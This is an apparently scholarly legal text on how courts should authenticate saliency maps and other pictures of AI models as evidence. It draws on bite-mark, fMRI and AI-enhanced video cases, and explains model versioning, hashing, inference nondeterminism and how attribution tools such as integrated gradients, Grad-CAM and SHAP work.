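In January 1991 police found Carla Terry's body in a snowbank in Hartford, Connecticut. A jury convicted Alfred Swinton of her murder ten years later, partly on a dentist's testimony that Swinton's teeth had made the bite marks on her breasts. On appeal, the court in *State v. Swinton* (Katz, 2004) had to decide whether prosecutors had laid a proper foundation for two sets of computer-made pictures. For one set, a forensic scientist had used a program called Lucis to bring out detail in an autopsy photograph of a bite mark. The other set, made in Adobe Photoshop, overlaid images of Swinton's teeth on the mark.

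Prosecutors argued that the enhancements needed only the usual foundation for a photograph. Katz disagreed, because Lucis revealed detail that nobody could see in the original. She also saw little use in classifying the pictures as animations or simulations, a distinction that later mattered in *Commonwealth v. Serge*. She preferred a single "fairly stringent" standard based on reliability, and took six factors from an evidence treatise to guide trial judges. She did not intend every factor to count equally.

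| Factor | Enhanced photographs (Lucis) | Overlays (Photoshop) |
|---|---|---|
| The field accepts the equipment as standard, and it was working properly | The scientist said it was standard and that forensic analysts relied on Lucis | The dentist could not say whether his field accepted the process |
| A qualified person operated it | The scientist had enhanced footprints, tyre prints and bite marks before | A chemistry professor operated it and did not testify |
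| The operator followed proper procedures for input and output | The scientist explained each step and repeated the enhancement for the jury | The dentist could say only that the professor "moved them together" |
| The software is reliable | Lucis had no editing features, and the scientist had tested it on a known bite | Photoshop can alter images, and nobody showed that it was reliable for this use |
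| The equipment was correctly programmed and operated | The scientist controlled the process throughout | The dentist had watched but could not explain it |
| The exhibit is the output in question | The scientist had produced the images | The dentist had watched the professor produce them |

The scientist, Timothy Palmbach, told jurors that an ordinary photograph contains about 255 layers of contrast, of which the eye can perceive at most 32. Lucis narrows the range displayed so that finer differences become visible. Palmbach did not know the algorithm and had seen no published error rate. His only evidence of accuracy was some marketing papers, an article and one experiment. For the experiment, the dentist, Constantine Karazulas, bit his own arm, and he and Palmbach compared an enhanced photograph of the bite with the original. Katz held that Palmbach knew enough about the process to lay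 the foundation.

Karazulas did much worse with the overlays. He had never used Photoshop for this kind of match, so he spent seven or eight hours watching the professor do it. When the judge asked how the program had made the teeth transparent, he replied, "Judge, you got me," and suggested that they needed an engineer. He also didn't know whether the software had allowed for the curve of the breast when it laid one flat image over another.

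The prosecutors argued that the photographs and the images of the teeth were authentic, so the combination must be authentic as well. The defence called this a "black-box phenomenon", and Katz agreed that authentic inputs were not enough. Under *Swinton*, a party with a saliency map must therefore prove separately what the tool did with the X-ray and the weights, even if both are authentic. The person who wrote the tool does not have to testify. An expert who runs it competently, can explain its steps and has tested it on a known case could satisfy the six factors.

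Katz still upheld the conviction because she concluded that the overlays had probably not changed the verdict. Karazulas had reached the same opinion in 1998, before anyone used either program, and there was other evidence against Swinton, including his alleged confessions.

The match was wrong. According to the Innocence Project's *Connecticut Man Exonerated After Serving 16 Years for a 1991 Murder* (2018), DNA tests in 2014 and 2015 found another man's DNA in swabs from the bite mark. Karazulas withdrew his testimony and acknowledged that it had no scientific basis. A judge vacated Swinton's conviction in June 2017. In March 2018, Associated Press (2018) reported that the murder charge had been dismissed after prosecutors said they would not retry him. Katz later returned to the case in a Law Tribune article, *Junk Science and the Evolution of Criminal Convictions*.

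Nothing in the later evidence suggests that Lucis distorted the photograph. The error was in concluding that one man's teeth had made the marks on the skin, and the six factors did not test that inference. The experiment on Karazulas's arm did not test it either. It could show that the program preserved a bite mark, but not that a dentist could tell who had made it. To test that, several people would have had to leave bite marks, and Karazulas would have had to pick out the right person without being told. The DNA swabs provided an independent check more than a decade after the trial. An expert could make the same kind of error with a saliency map by drawing the wrong conclusion from the red corner, even if the tool ran correctly.

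Connecticut's highest court later limited *Swinton*'s reach in *State v. Melendez*. According to eDiscovery Law's *State v. Melendez* (2009), the court distinguished technologies that present evidence from those that create it. It placed unmodified surveillance video in the first group, so the camera operator only had to confirm that it was the footage he had watched during filming. A screenshot of the chest-scan model's score might qualify for that simpler treatment, but the saliency map would not, because it did not exist until the expert ran the tool.

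### Brain scans as lie detectors

Federal prosecutors charged Lorne Semrau with healthcare fraud over billing by his two companies, which provided psychiatric care to nursing home patients. To support his claim that he had not meant to cheat anyone, he offered the results of a lie detection test that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity in different parts of the brain. Steven Laken, who had patented his own version of the test, was ready to testify that Semrau had been generally truthful about his billing decisions.

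Stranch (2012) wrote in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* that no court had ruled on such evidence before. The trial judge excluded it, and the Sixth Circuit agreed. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) notes that the appeals court relied on both Rule 702, on expert methods, and Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence whose dangers substantially outweigh its value.

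Laken put the test's accuracy at 86 to 97 percent based on his laboratory studies, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Semrau*. But *The New Lie Detector Test* (2012) reports that the trial judge found the error rate too high even in research that supported the method. Applying the test outside the laboratory was a larger difficulty. In an experiment, researchers can tell volunteers when to lie and check the scanner's results against those instructions. Nobody could check a result about Semrau's past intentions that way, and he had far more at stake than a volunteer. Standards for using the test in real disputes did not yet exist.

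Models with a planted flaw serve the same role in testing saliency tools as the volunteers did. Finding the flaw is evidence that a tool can work, but weaker evidence that it worked on a hospital's model, which may be much larger and trained on messier data. An opponent could cite *Semrau* to argue that a high score on planted flaws does not establish reliability in the case at hand.

*Objective Brains, Prejudicial Images* raises the further concern that experts select extreme images from earlier kinds of brain scan for publication, and that viewers may take them for objective photographs of a condition such as madness. Experts can select saliency maps just as easily. If an expert made forty maps and brought one to court, the other thirty-nine are part of the evidence about whether the method works.

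Stranch allowed that scientific progress might one day tip the Rule 403 balance in favor of admitting lie detection by brain scan. Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* reproduces the passage. Stranch also quoted Laken as saying of his test, "I would subject myself to this over a jury any day."

### Video sharpened by AI

In 2021 a bystander used a phone to film about ten seconds of a shooting in Washington State. Prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder. The original video was already in evidence when his lawyers offered a second version. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports that the defense expert sharpened the original with an AI program from Topaz Labs because he considered it blurred and blocky. He came from creative video production and had not worked on a criminal case before. Topaz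 strongly recommends against using its AI for forensic or legal purposes.

The judge excluded the new version on 29 March 2024, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*. Washington uses the *Frye* test of general acceptance, so the outcome depended partly on whose acceptance counted. The program was popular with film-makers, but according to Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*, the judge held that the relevant specialists were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it. Mealey's *Washington Judge Excludes AI-Enhanced Video From Murder Trial* (2024) adds that the judge regarded the evidence as opaque and impossible for other experts to review.

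Jurors could have played the original and enhanced videos and confirmed that the same people moved in the same directions, but they could not have confirmed the added detail, because the original lacked it. Palmbach had testified that Lucis kept every pixel of the bite-mark photograph and changed only which differences in contrast stood out. The Topaz program, prosecutors objected, had instead predicted what the missing parts of the image should look like. A fairer test would be to film a scene with a good camera, reduce the footage to the quality of the phone video, run the program on it and compare the result with the good footage.

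*Puloka* is a trial court's ruling on an AI-made picture of a street. Other courts don't have to follow it, but its reasoning about specialists could still matter to a picture of an AI model. Many radiologists may be used to heat maps, and hospital software may include them, but that wouldn't show that the colours match what a model computes. A judge who followed *Puloka* would probably ask what researchers who test these methods think of them.

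It may also matter who offers the evidence. Cole cites Shniderman, a scholar who suspects that courts have excluded lie detection less for scientific reasons than because it is nearly always defendants who want it. The cases here fit that suspicion only loosely. Semrau and Puloka were defendants and lost, but the prosecutors in Swinton also lost on the overlays, though the conviction stood. In the chest-scan case both sides have reasons to want a picture, so the hospital would be unwise to argue for a standard that its own heat maps could not meet.

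### What could check a picture of a model

For a chest-scan model, the closest thing to surgery is to change something in the scan and run the model again. Suppose the plaintiff's scan scored 0.12 for pneumonia, and the hospital recalls patients who score above 0.50. Her expert replaces the marker with one in another hospital's style and leaves the rest of the scan unchanged. If the score rises to 0.61, she has evidence, independent of the saliency tool, that the marker mattered. If it rises only to 0.13, her map has a serious problem, however brightly it highlights the corner. She would still need to show that the editing itself had not disturbed the model, but she can test that too.

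An expert can copy a model exactly and run the copy on the same scan a thousand times, with one change each time. She can also alter the model's internal parts. If a circuit diagram has a box labelled "corner letter", she can switch that part off and see whether the score changes. The other side's expert can then repeat the work, which Puloka's video enhancement apparently did not allow. Nobody could test Semrau this way, because his billing decisions lay in the past and no scientist could give him a different intention and scan him again. Even an X-ray of a leg is harder to check, since a surgeon has to injure the patient to look inside.

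A test of this kind supports only the specific claim it checks. The doctors in *Carlson* vouched for the position of certain bones, not for every shadow on the plate. Changing the marker gives the jury no evidence about the faint colours over the plaintiff's heart. Similarly, switching off one box in a circuit diagram does not verify the other boxes or the arrows between them.

The plaintiff also needs access to the model, which the hospital or its supplier controls. Courts dealt with a similar imbalance in injury cases, where the plaintiff controlled the body in dispute. A note published with *Carlson* cites a Minnesota decision that a court could order a plaintiff to undergo a physical examination and dismiss the case if the plaintiff refused. An order letting the plaintiff's expert run the model would serve much the same purpose, though the developer would probably object that it would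 expose trade secrets.

If the rerun succeeds, the plaintiff may not need the map, because the two scores, 0.12 and 0.61, show the letter's effect more directly than a red corner does. Albert wanted the X-ray in *Carlson* because words alone could hardly convey the position of the bones to an average juror. A saliency map adds less when the claim is only that one letter changed one number. It may be more useful earlier, when the expert does not yet know which part of the scan to change. There is a stronger reason to show the jury a circuit diagram, because a dozen tested connections are hard to follow without a drawing.

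All of this depends on the expert having the right model. If the supplier updated the software between the plaintiff's visit and the lawsuit, the expert might learn little about the score that led to her being sent home, even from a perfect experiment on the new version.

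## Proving which model is depicted, and at what time

Nobody remembers the state of a chest-scan model on the night of a missed diagnosis the way a witness might remember how an intersection looked. The plaintiff has to prove the model's state with records, and her expert has to make the saliency map from the same snapshot that scored the scan. A snapshot is an exact set of weights plus the code and settings needed to run it.

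### What has to match

An expert who has the right weights can still depict the wrong system. If the hospital's software shrinks and crops each scan before passing it to the model, and the expert skips that step, her map may highlight a marker that the model never received.

| What must match | How a change could alter the answer | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining changes what the model has learned | The weight file and its hash |
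| Code | A new release may carry out the same calculation differently | An archived copy of the software, with version numbers |
| Numerical precision | Keeping fewer digits rounds every step | The settings file |
| Preprocessing, or a chatbot's system prompt (its standing instructions) | Cropping can remove a marker; a new instruction can change every reply | The preprocessing code or the full prompt |
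| Sampling settings | Many text generators choose words partly at random | Temperature, random seed and similar values |
| Retrieved data | A chatbot that looks things up may find a different document | A copy of what it retrieved |
| The input | A compressed copy of a scan lacks some of the original's detail | The original file and its hash |

The chest-scan model has no sampling settings and retrieves nothing, so its list is shorter than a chatbot's. *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) proposes a reporting checklist for medical models that includes the software used to run the model, its version numbers and the numerical precision. The checklist is meant for comparing models' speed, but a lawyer could adapt it for a document request.

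Small details can change a model's answers. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that one Llama language model's template inserted the current date into the system prompt. When their test runs extended past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts got different answers when they would otherwise have gotten matching ones.

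The hospital's cut-off score also belongs on the list, because the decision to send the plaintiff home depended on the cut-off as well as the model's score. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a model on X-rays from one hospital and tested it on scans from Stanford. The model still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs fairly well, but with its old cut-off it caught fewer than 1% of them, compared with 42% at the original hospital.

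### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight in its last decimal place gives a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so two different files will practically never share one by accident. Older functions such as MD5 are less safe because someone can deliberately build two files with the same hash.

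If the hash of the expert's weight file matches the hash of the supplier's, she has an exact copy. A mismatch is weaker evidence that the models differ, since saving the same weights in a new file format changes the hash. She would then have to load both files and compare the weights directly.

Since December 2017, a party in federal court has been able to prove that a copy matches the original without calling a witness. Rule 902(14) accepts a certificate from a qualified person who checked that the two have the same hash. Rule 902(13) also accepts a qualified person's certificate for records that an electronic system generates, such as logs, if the certificate shows that the system "produces an accurate result". Joseph explains in *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* that a Rule 902(13) certificate follows the procedure for certifying business records but needs no proof that the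 record was made in the ordinary course of business. The party must give written notice before trial and let the other side inspect the record and the certificate.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed these shortcuts because it had found that parties rarely have a legitimate dispute about whether electronic evidence is authentic. They could easily have one about which version of a model scored a scan. In its notes, the committee accepts that an opponent may need a forensic expert to mount a challenge, and that this affects how much notice is fair. A plaintiff who serves her certificate a week before trial might therefore not be allowed to rely on it.

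The certificate must also contain enough information to authenticate the item if the signer testified to that information in court. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a Mississippi case about data on a UPS truck's movements. The federal court held that the data was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that collected it.

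### What a hash leaves open

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show what anyone did with it. In an example from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, prosecutors certify their copy of a hard drive, but the defendant can still dispute that he put certain information on the drive. Similarly, the supplier of the chest-scan model could certify that the expert's file matches one in its archive, even if that file never ran at the hospital.

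Deployment logs can close that gap. The most useful log would record, for each scan:

- the time, and a hash or unique identifier of the scan;
- the hash of the weights, calculated when the software loaded them;
- the versions of the code, preprocessing and settings;
- the machine that ran the model;
- the score to many decimal places, and the cut-off then in force.

A log that records only "version 1.0" is weaker evidence, because someone typed that label into a settings file and could have forgotten to change it after an update. An engineer who certifies the log under Rule 902(13) should therefore explain how the software obtained each entry and whether its clock was correct.

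The expert can then check the log by running the archived snapshot on the plaintiff's original scan file to see whether it scores 0.12 again. One match to two decimal places would be modest evidence, since another version could easily produce the same score. If she reran 500 other logged scans and every score matched to five decimal places, it would be very hard to argue that she had the wrong model.

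### Why the same model can give different answers

A rerun may not match exactly even when the expert has everything right. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

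The order of additions depends on the hardware, the software and often the number of requests that a server handles together. A user who sends the same question twice may get different answers because other people were using the server. The forum post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* summarises a test in which the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. After it fixed the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

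Several teams have measured the problem in language models set to pick the likeliest word every time, which should remove any randomness:

- Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three types of graphics processor. Depending on the model and the test, 31% to 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of processors. On the same processor, up to 25% of paired runs differed.
- Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, kept the weights, settings and hardware the same and changed only the software that ran the model. The choice of software moved one model's score on a mathematics test by up to 16.6 percentage points. Two of the programs disagreed on more than 360 of its 1,319 questions. Some of the differences came from default settings that a careful user could correct.
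- According to Cooper and colleagues, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9% across 12 hardware and software configurations.

These figures would be misleading if a lawyer applied them to the chest-scan model. A text generator chooses one word after another, so a rounding difference that changes an early word can change everything after it. But a scan classifier produces its score in one pass, and rounding normally affects only the last few decimal places.

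Splitting a model across several processors can still change a close decision. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, ran medical models on one processor and then on several, with the same weights and images. In one test, a model labelled an abdominal CT scan correctly on the usual setup but called it a chest X-ray when split across two processors. The researchers searched for tiny alterations to each image that would make the two setups disagree, and for models that handle only images, they succeeded with 21% to 43% of inputs. Because they were looking for disagreements, these figures don't show how often ordinary scans are affected.

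The plaintiff's score of 0.12 was far below the cut-off of 0.50, so rounding is a poor explanation for why the hospital sent her home. It would be a much better explanation for a patient who scored 0.499. Before rerunning the plaintiff's scan, the expert should use the other logged scans to set the largest mismatch she will accept.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one way to run language models with a fixed order of additions. This makes an expert's own runs repeatable, but it may not reproduce a disputed answer that came from a busy server in its ordinary mode. An expert examining a chatbot's answer would do better to run the model many times under the original settings and report how often the answer appears.

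### When the expert can reach only an online interface

If the supplier runs the model on its own servers and the expert can only submit scans and receive scores, she can't hash the weights or make a saliency map or circuit diagram that requires access to the model's internals. She can change the marker and resubmit the scan, but she has to show that the same model scored both the original and the changed version.

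Suppliers don't always announce changes to their models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 online language models over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. Nobody could confirm that every suspected change was real, and two of the companies responsible declined to share details. OpenAI has offered users a "system fingerprint" with each answer to help them track such changes, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). A user who might later dispute an answer should save its fingerprint.

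Researchers have also developed statistical tests of whether an interface serves a particular model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) had a model with published weights continue 25 short Wikipedia passages, about ten times each, and then collected continuations from the interface under test. They scored any two continuations of the same passage by counting the positions where the text matched. The distance between the model and the interface is the average score among the model's continuations, plus the average among the interface's, minus twice the average between the two sets.

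Suppose two continuations from the published model match at 20 of 50 positions on average, as do two from the interface, but one from the model and one from the interface match at only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14), or 12. To learn whether 12 is large, the tester repeatedly draws both groups from the published model and counts how often the distance reaches 12 by chance.

In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It was much weaker when the only change was a modest reduction in numerical precision. In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

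A failed test does not prove that a provider used different weights. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *API-TAIL* that honest providers choose their own sampling settings, repetition penalties and system prompts, all of which change the text. Their test measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. Across 26 interfaces with no known irregularities, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. But when one provider openly added its own system prompt, the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones.

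The team also simulated providers that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, their test detected at least 69% of these providers in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, which had to allow for the same range of honest settings, detected none in the two settings where the team compared the tests.

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of the requests. This is a problem for litigants, because a dispute about a model's identity will often concern whether the supplier had already installed the next version.

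Passing the test also does not prove that the models are the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns against treating a pass as certifying faithful service. A provider that recognises a test's prompts can send only those to the right model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

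An expert who relies on such a test can testify whether she found a difference between two sets of answers, but she can't connect today's interface to a decision made a year ago unless someone saved answers from that time. For the chest-scan model, she could use the hospital's old scores. If she resubmits the old scans and gets the same scores, she doesn't need elaborate statistics.

### When the expert studied a substitute

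An expert without access to the hospital's model may study an open model of similar design, but her pictures then depict the open model. Similar accuracy does not make it a fair substitute. Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks of different designs on the same X-rays, with overall accuracy scores of 0.847 and 0.837, and mapped both with Grad-CAM, a common saliency tool. The map's brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with the other. Part of the gap may reflect the tool, which suited the second network poorly, but an expert who had studied only one network could not have predicted the other's maps.

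The picture is stronger evidence if the supplier built its product from the open model, but further training changes the weights. Gao and colleagues gave a Llama model a little extra training on computer code. Even after one pass through the new data, their test succeeded more than half the time in detecting a change in how the model continued Wikipedia passages. An expert shouldn't assume that a supplier's adjustments left the part she studied unchanged. She can use the open model to explain how shortcut learning works, and the lawyer should offer the picture only for that purpose.

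### Keeping the old model and getting to it

Most of these difficulties disappear if someone keeps the snapshot. In federal civil cases, parties must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), if a party fails to do so and nobody can restore or replace what was lost, the judge may order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The judge may tell jurors to presume the lost information was unfavourable, or end the case, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of it.

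An ordinary software update could accidentally destroy the evidence. The plaintiff's lawyer should therefore write to the hospital and the supplier early, asking for the weights, code, settings and logs by name. A hospital that has preserved every email may not realise that its supplier overwrites the old weights. Cost is a weak excuse for losing them, since a DenseNet-121, one of the networks Chapagai and colleagues trained, has about eight million weights, which fit in roughly 32 megabytes.

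Rule 34 lets a party inspect, copy, test or sample electronic information that another party controls, so the plaintiff can ask to run the model as well as copy it. If the supplier is not a party to the case, the plaintiff will need a subpoena and may need it quickly, because non-parties often have no duty to keep evidence until they are subpoenaed.

Courts have issued similar orders. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court granted a murder defendant's experts access to the source code of a DNA analysis program, under a protective order. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. Together, these orders cover most of what the plaintiff would ask for, though neither required anyone to preserve and run an old model.

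Some developers keep old weights voluntarily. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights would prevent the worst loss, but a litigant would also need the code and settings from the time, and the commitment does not by itself entitle an opponent's expert to use the weights. The supplier of a hospital's model may have made no such commitment, so a hospital should ask for preservation and access in its contract.

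If the weights are gone, the expert cannot recover them by testing. She could still sort the hospital's old scores by marker style, and might find that patients with one style scored lower, but she could not find out what the plaintiff's own scan would have scored with a different marker.

### Three updates to the chest-scan model

Suppose version 1.0 scored the plaintiff's scan on 3 March 2025. The supplier installed three more versions before her expert inspected the system in May 2026. What the expert can say depends on which of the four versions she can run.

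| Version | What differs from the night of the diagnosis | What the expert can say |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, in use on 3 March 2025 | Nothing: the hash, the log and the score of 0.12 all match | "This map comes from the model that scored her scan, with the same settings." |
| 1.1, installed June 2025 | Same weights, lower numerical precision | "The weights are the same. On 500 logged scans, no score moved by more than 0.002." |
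| 1.2, installed October 2025 | Same weights and lower precision; the software now crops the edges of each scan | "The weights are the same, but the marker no longer reaches the model." |
| 2.0, installed February 2026 | New weights, trained on scans from more hospitals | "This map shows how the current model handles her scan." |

The weight file did not change in version 1.1, so the expert should try to switch back to the earlier precision. If she can't, she should say so, because the map may have changed even if the scores did not.

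A map made with version 1.2 could badly mislead a jury. It would show no red in the corner, and the hospital might offer that as proof that the model ignored the marker. The expert needs the old preprocessing code. If the supplier has lost it, she can try to rewrite it and check her version against the logged scores from March 2025.

She can say almost nothing about the diagnosis from version 2.0. If it does not respond to the marker, the supplier may have fixed the problem since the diagnosis. Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which covers later safety improvements, would bar the plaintiff from using that fix to prove that the old version was defective. If version 2.0 does respond to the marker, the old version may have done so too, but it had different weights and nobody has tested it. Even a score of exactly 0.12 from version 2.0 would not help, since two models can give the same scan the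 same score for different reasons.

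## Testing saliency maps and feature visualisations against the model

Suppose the plaintiff's expert has version 1.0, the snapshot that scored the scan. She can remake the map and test it, but first she has to say what its colours measure, which depends on the tool and how she runs it.

### How software makes a saliency map

The simplest tool uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel gets slightly brighter. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.002, the gradient for that pixel is −0.2. Software can compute the gradients for all the pixels at once and colour the scan accordingly. If the expert shows only the size of each gradient and not its sign, the jury can't tell whether brightening the marker would raise or lower the score.

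A gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model with one input, whose score rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the input alone produced the score.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the scan with a reference input called a baseline, often a black image. The software turns the baseline into the scan in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by how much that pixel changed:

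IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's score, x is the scan, x′ is the baseline, i is one pixel, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the scan. The values for all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the scan's score minus the baseline's.

The choice of baseline can greatly change how much credit each input gets. Suppose a model computes F = x₁ × x₂, and both inputs are 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), the inputs rise together. The gradient for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which averages 1/2 along the way, so x₁ gets a credit of 1/2, and so does x₂. From a baseline of (0, 1), x₂ stays at 1, so the gradient for x₁ is always 1. That gives x₁ all the credit and x₂ none, because x₂ never changes.

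| Baseline | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Sum of credits | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Both rows are correct. A witness who calls either one "accurate" has not said anything definite until she names the baseline.

The same problem could affect the plaintiff's map. Healthy, air-filled lungs look dark on an X-ray, while a side marker, usually made of lead, looks white. With a black baseline, the formula multiplies the marker's gradients by large numbers and those of the darkest lung areas by numbers near zero. This multiplication could account for part of the contrast between the red corner and the blue lungs.

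The expert could instead use the same scan with another hospital's marker as the baseline. Every pixel outside the marker would get exactly zero, and the marker would get the whole difference in score. This map would fit the plaintiff's claim well, but the lungs would be blue however much the model relied on them. If the software scales its colours to the largest value, the corner would be bright red whether the swap changed the score by 0.49 or by 0.01.

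Grad-CAM works on larger areas. Many image models contain layers that produce grids of activations, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine these grids as follows:

1. Choose the score to explain and a layer, usually the last one that still has a grid.
2. For each feature map, compute the gradient of the score with respect to every cell, and average the gradients to get one weight.
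3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results together.
4. Set every negative total to zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

In two of the networks used, the grid was only 14 by 14 cells. A small side marker could fit inside one cell, so the map could not separate the marker from what was next to it.

Step 4 causes a more serious problem for the plaintiff. She claims that the marker lowered her pneumonia score, but Grad-CAM keeps only the areas that raise the score it explains. A faithful map of the pneumonia score should therefore leave the corner blank, and a red corner would be evidence against her. Her expert needs a map that explains the "no pneumonia" score instead. If the expert can't say which score the map explains, nobody can tell which side it helps.

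*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. For an X-ray, the players can be regions of the scan and the payout is the model's score. The software hides different combinations of regions and measures how much the score changes when it reveals each region. A region's SHAP value is the average change over every order in which the software could reveal the regions.

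Suppose there are only two regions, the marker and the lungs. The model gives a score of 0.40 with both hidden, 0.20 with only the marker visible, 0.60 with only the lungs visible and 0.12 with both visible. Revealing the marker first lowers the score by 0.20, and revealing it second lowers the score by 0.48, so its SHAP value, the average change, is −0.34. The value for the lungs is +0.06, the average of +0.20 when they are revealed first and −0.08 when they are revealed second. The two values add up to −0.28, which is the change from 0.40 to 0.12.

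A witness who told the jury that the marker lowered the plaintiff's score by 0.34 would be wrong, because hiding the marker on her actual scan changes the score by 0.48. The 0.34 figure is an average that includes an X-ray with no visible lungs.

| Tool | Choices the expert makes |
|---|---|
| Gradient map | Whether to show direction or only size; whether to average the maps of several noisy copies of the scan |
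| Integrated gradients | The baseline; the number of steps |
| Grad-CAM | The layer; whether to keep negative values |
| SHAP | How to divide the scan into regions; what to put in place of a hidden region; how many combinations to sample |
| All four | Which score to explain; the colour scale; how much faint colour to cut off |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these tools, concludes that none is free of assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. An opponent could turn that checklist into a disclosure request.

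Mathematics does not settle which tool is right either. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose score is the smaller of its two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while the rule behind SHAP splits it equally. They call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their type to treat interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it offers repaired versions. An expert who testifies that integrated gradients are the one mathematically correct tool should expect to be cross-examined on these points.

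### How software makes a feature visualisation

Software makes a synthetic feature visualisation of one unit, such as an artificial neuron or one of the feature maps that Grad-CAM uses, by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting every pixel slightly to increase the unit's activation.

Without constraints, this process tends to produce something like coloured static. Researchers therefore add regularisers, rules that favour more natural-looking images. The software looks for the image x that maximises a(x) − λR(x), where a is the activation, R is a penalty for features such as sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Some of what a juror would recognise in the picture comes from the penalty and not from the model. If the picture shows a smooth letter "R", the expert should show what happens to the letter when she lowers λ.

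A display of top-activating examples shows the real images that activate the unit most strongly. It avoids regularisers, but the result depends on which images were searched. If every scan came from one hospital, the top ten would all have that hospital's marker, even if the unit responded only to ribs. A fairer display would draw on several hospitals and include scans that activate the unit weakly.

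Software that searches for a neuron's ideal input can produce a picture that looks completely different from the images that activate the neuron most. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat another researcher's example of a neuron that responds to images of static, for which the software may produce a plain grey square.

### Reproducing the picture

The easiest test is to reproduce the picture. The opposing expert should be able to run the same tool on the same snapshot and scan, with the same settings, and get the same numbers. She should compare the numbers, not the colours, because changing the colour scale can make identical results look different.

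Some tools involve chance. A sampled version of SHAP picks its combinations of regions at random, and a feature visualisation starts from random noise. The expert should run these tools several times and show how the results vary. If the corner is red in six runs out of ten, the expert should also tell the jury that it was not red in the other four.

Integrated gradients allow a further check, because the values assigned to the pixels should add up to the scan's score minus the baseline's. If the plaintiff's scan scores 0.12 and the black baseline scores 0.30, the total should be −0.18. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise adding steps if it is further off. This check can catch a calculation error, but any baseline that scores 0.30 would give the same total, however much the maps differed.

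### The randomised control

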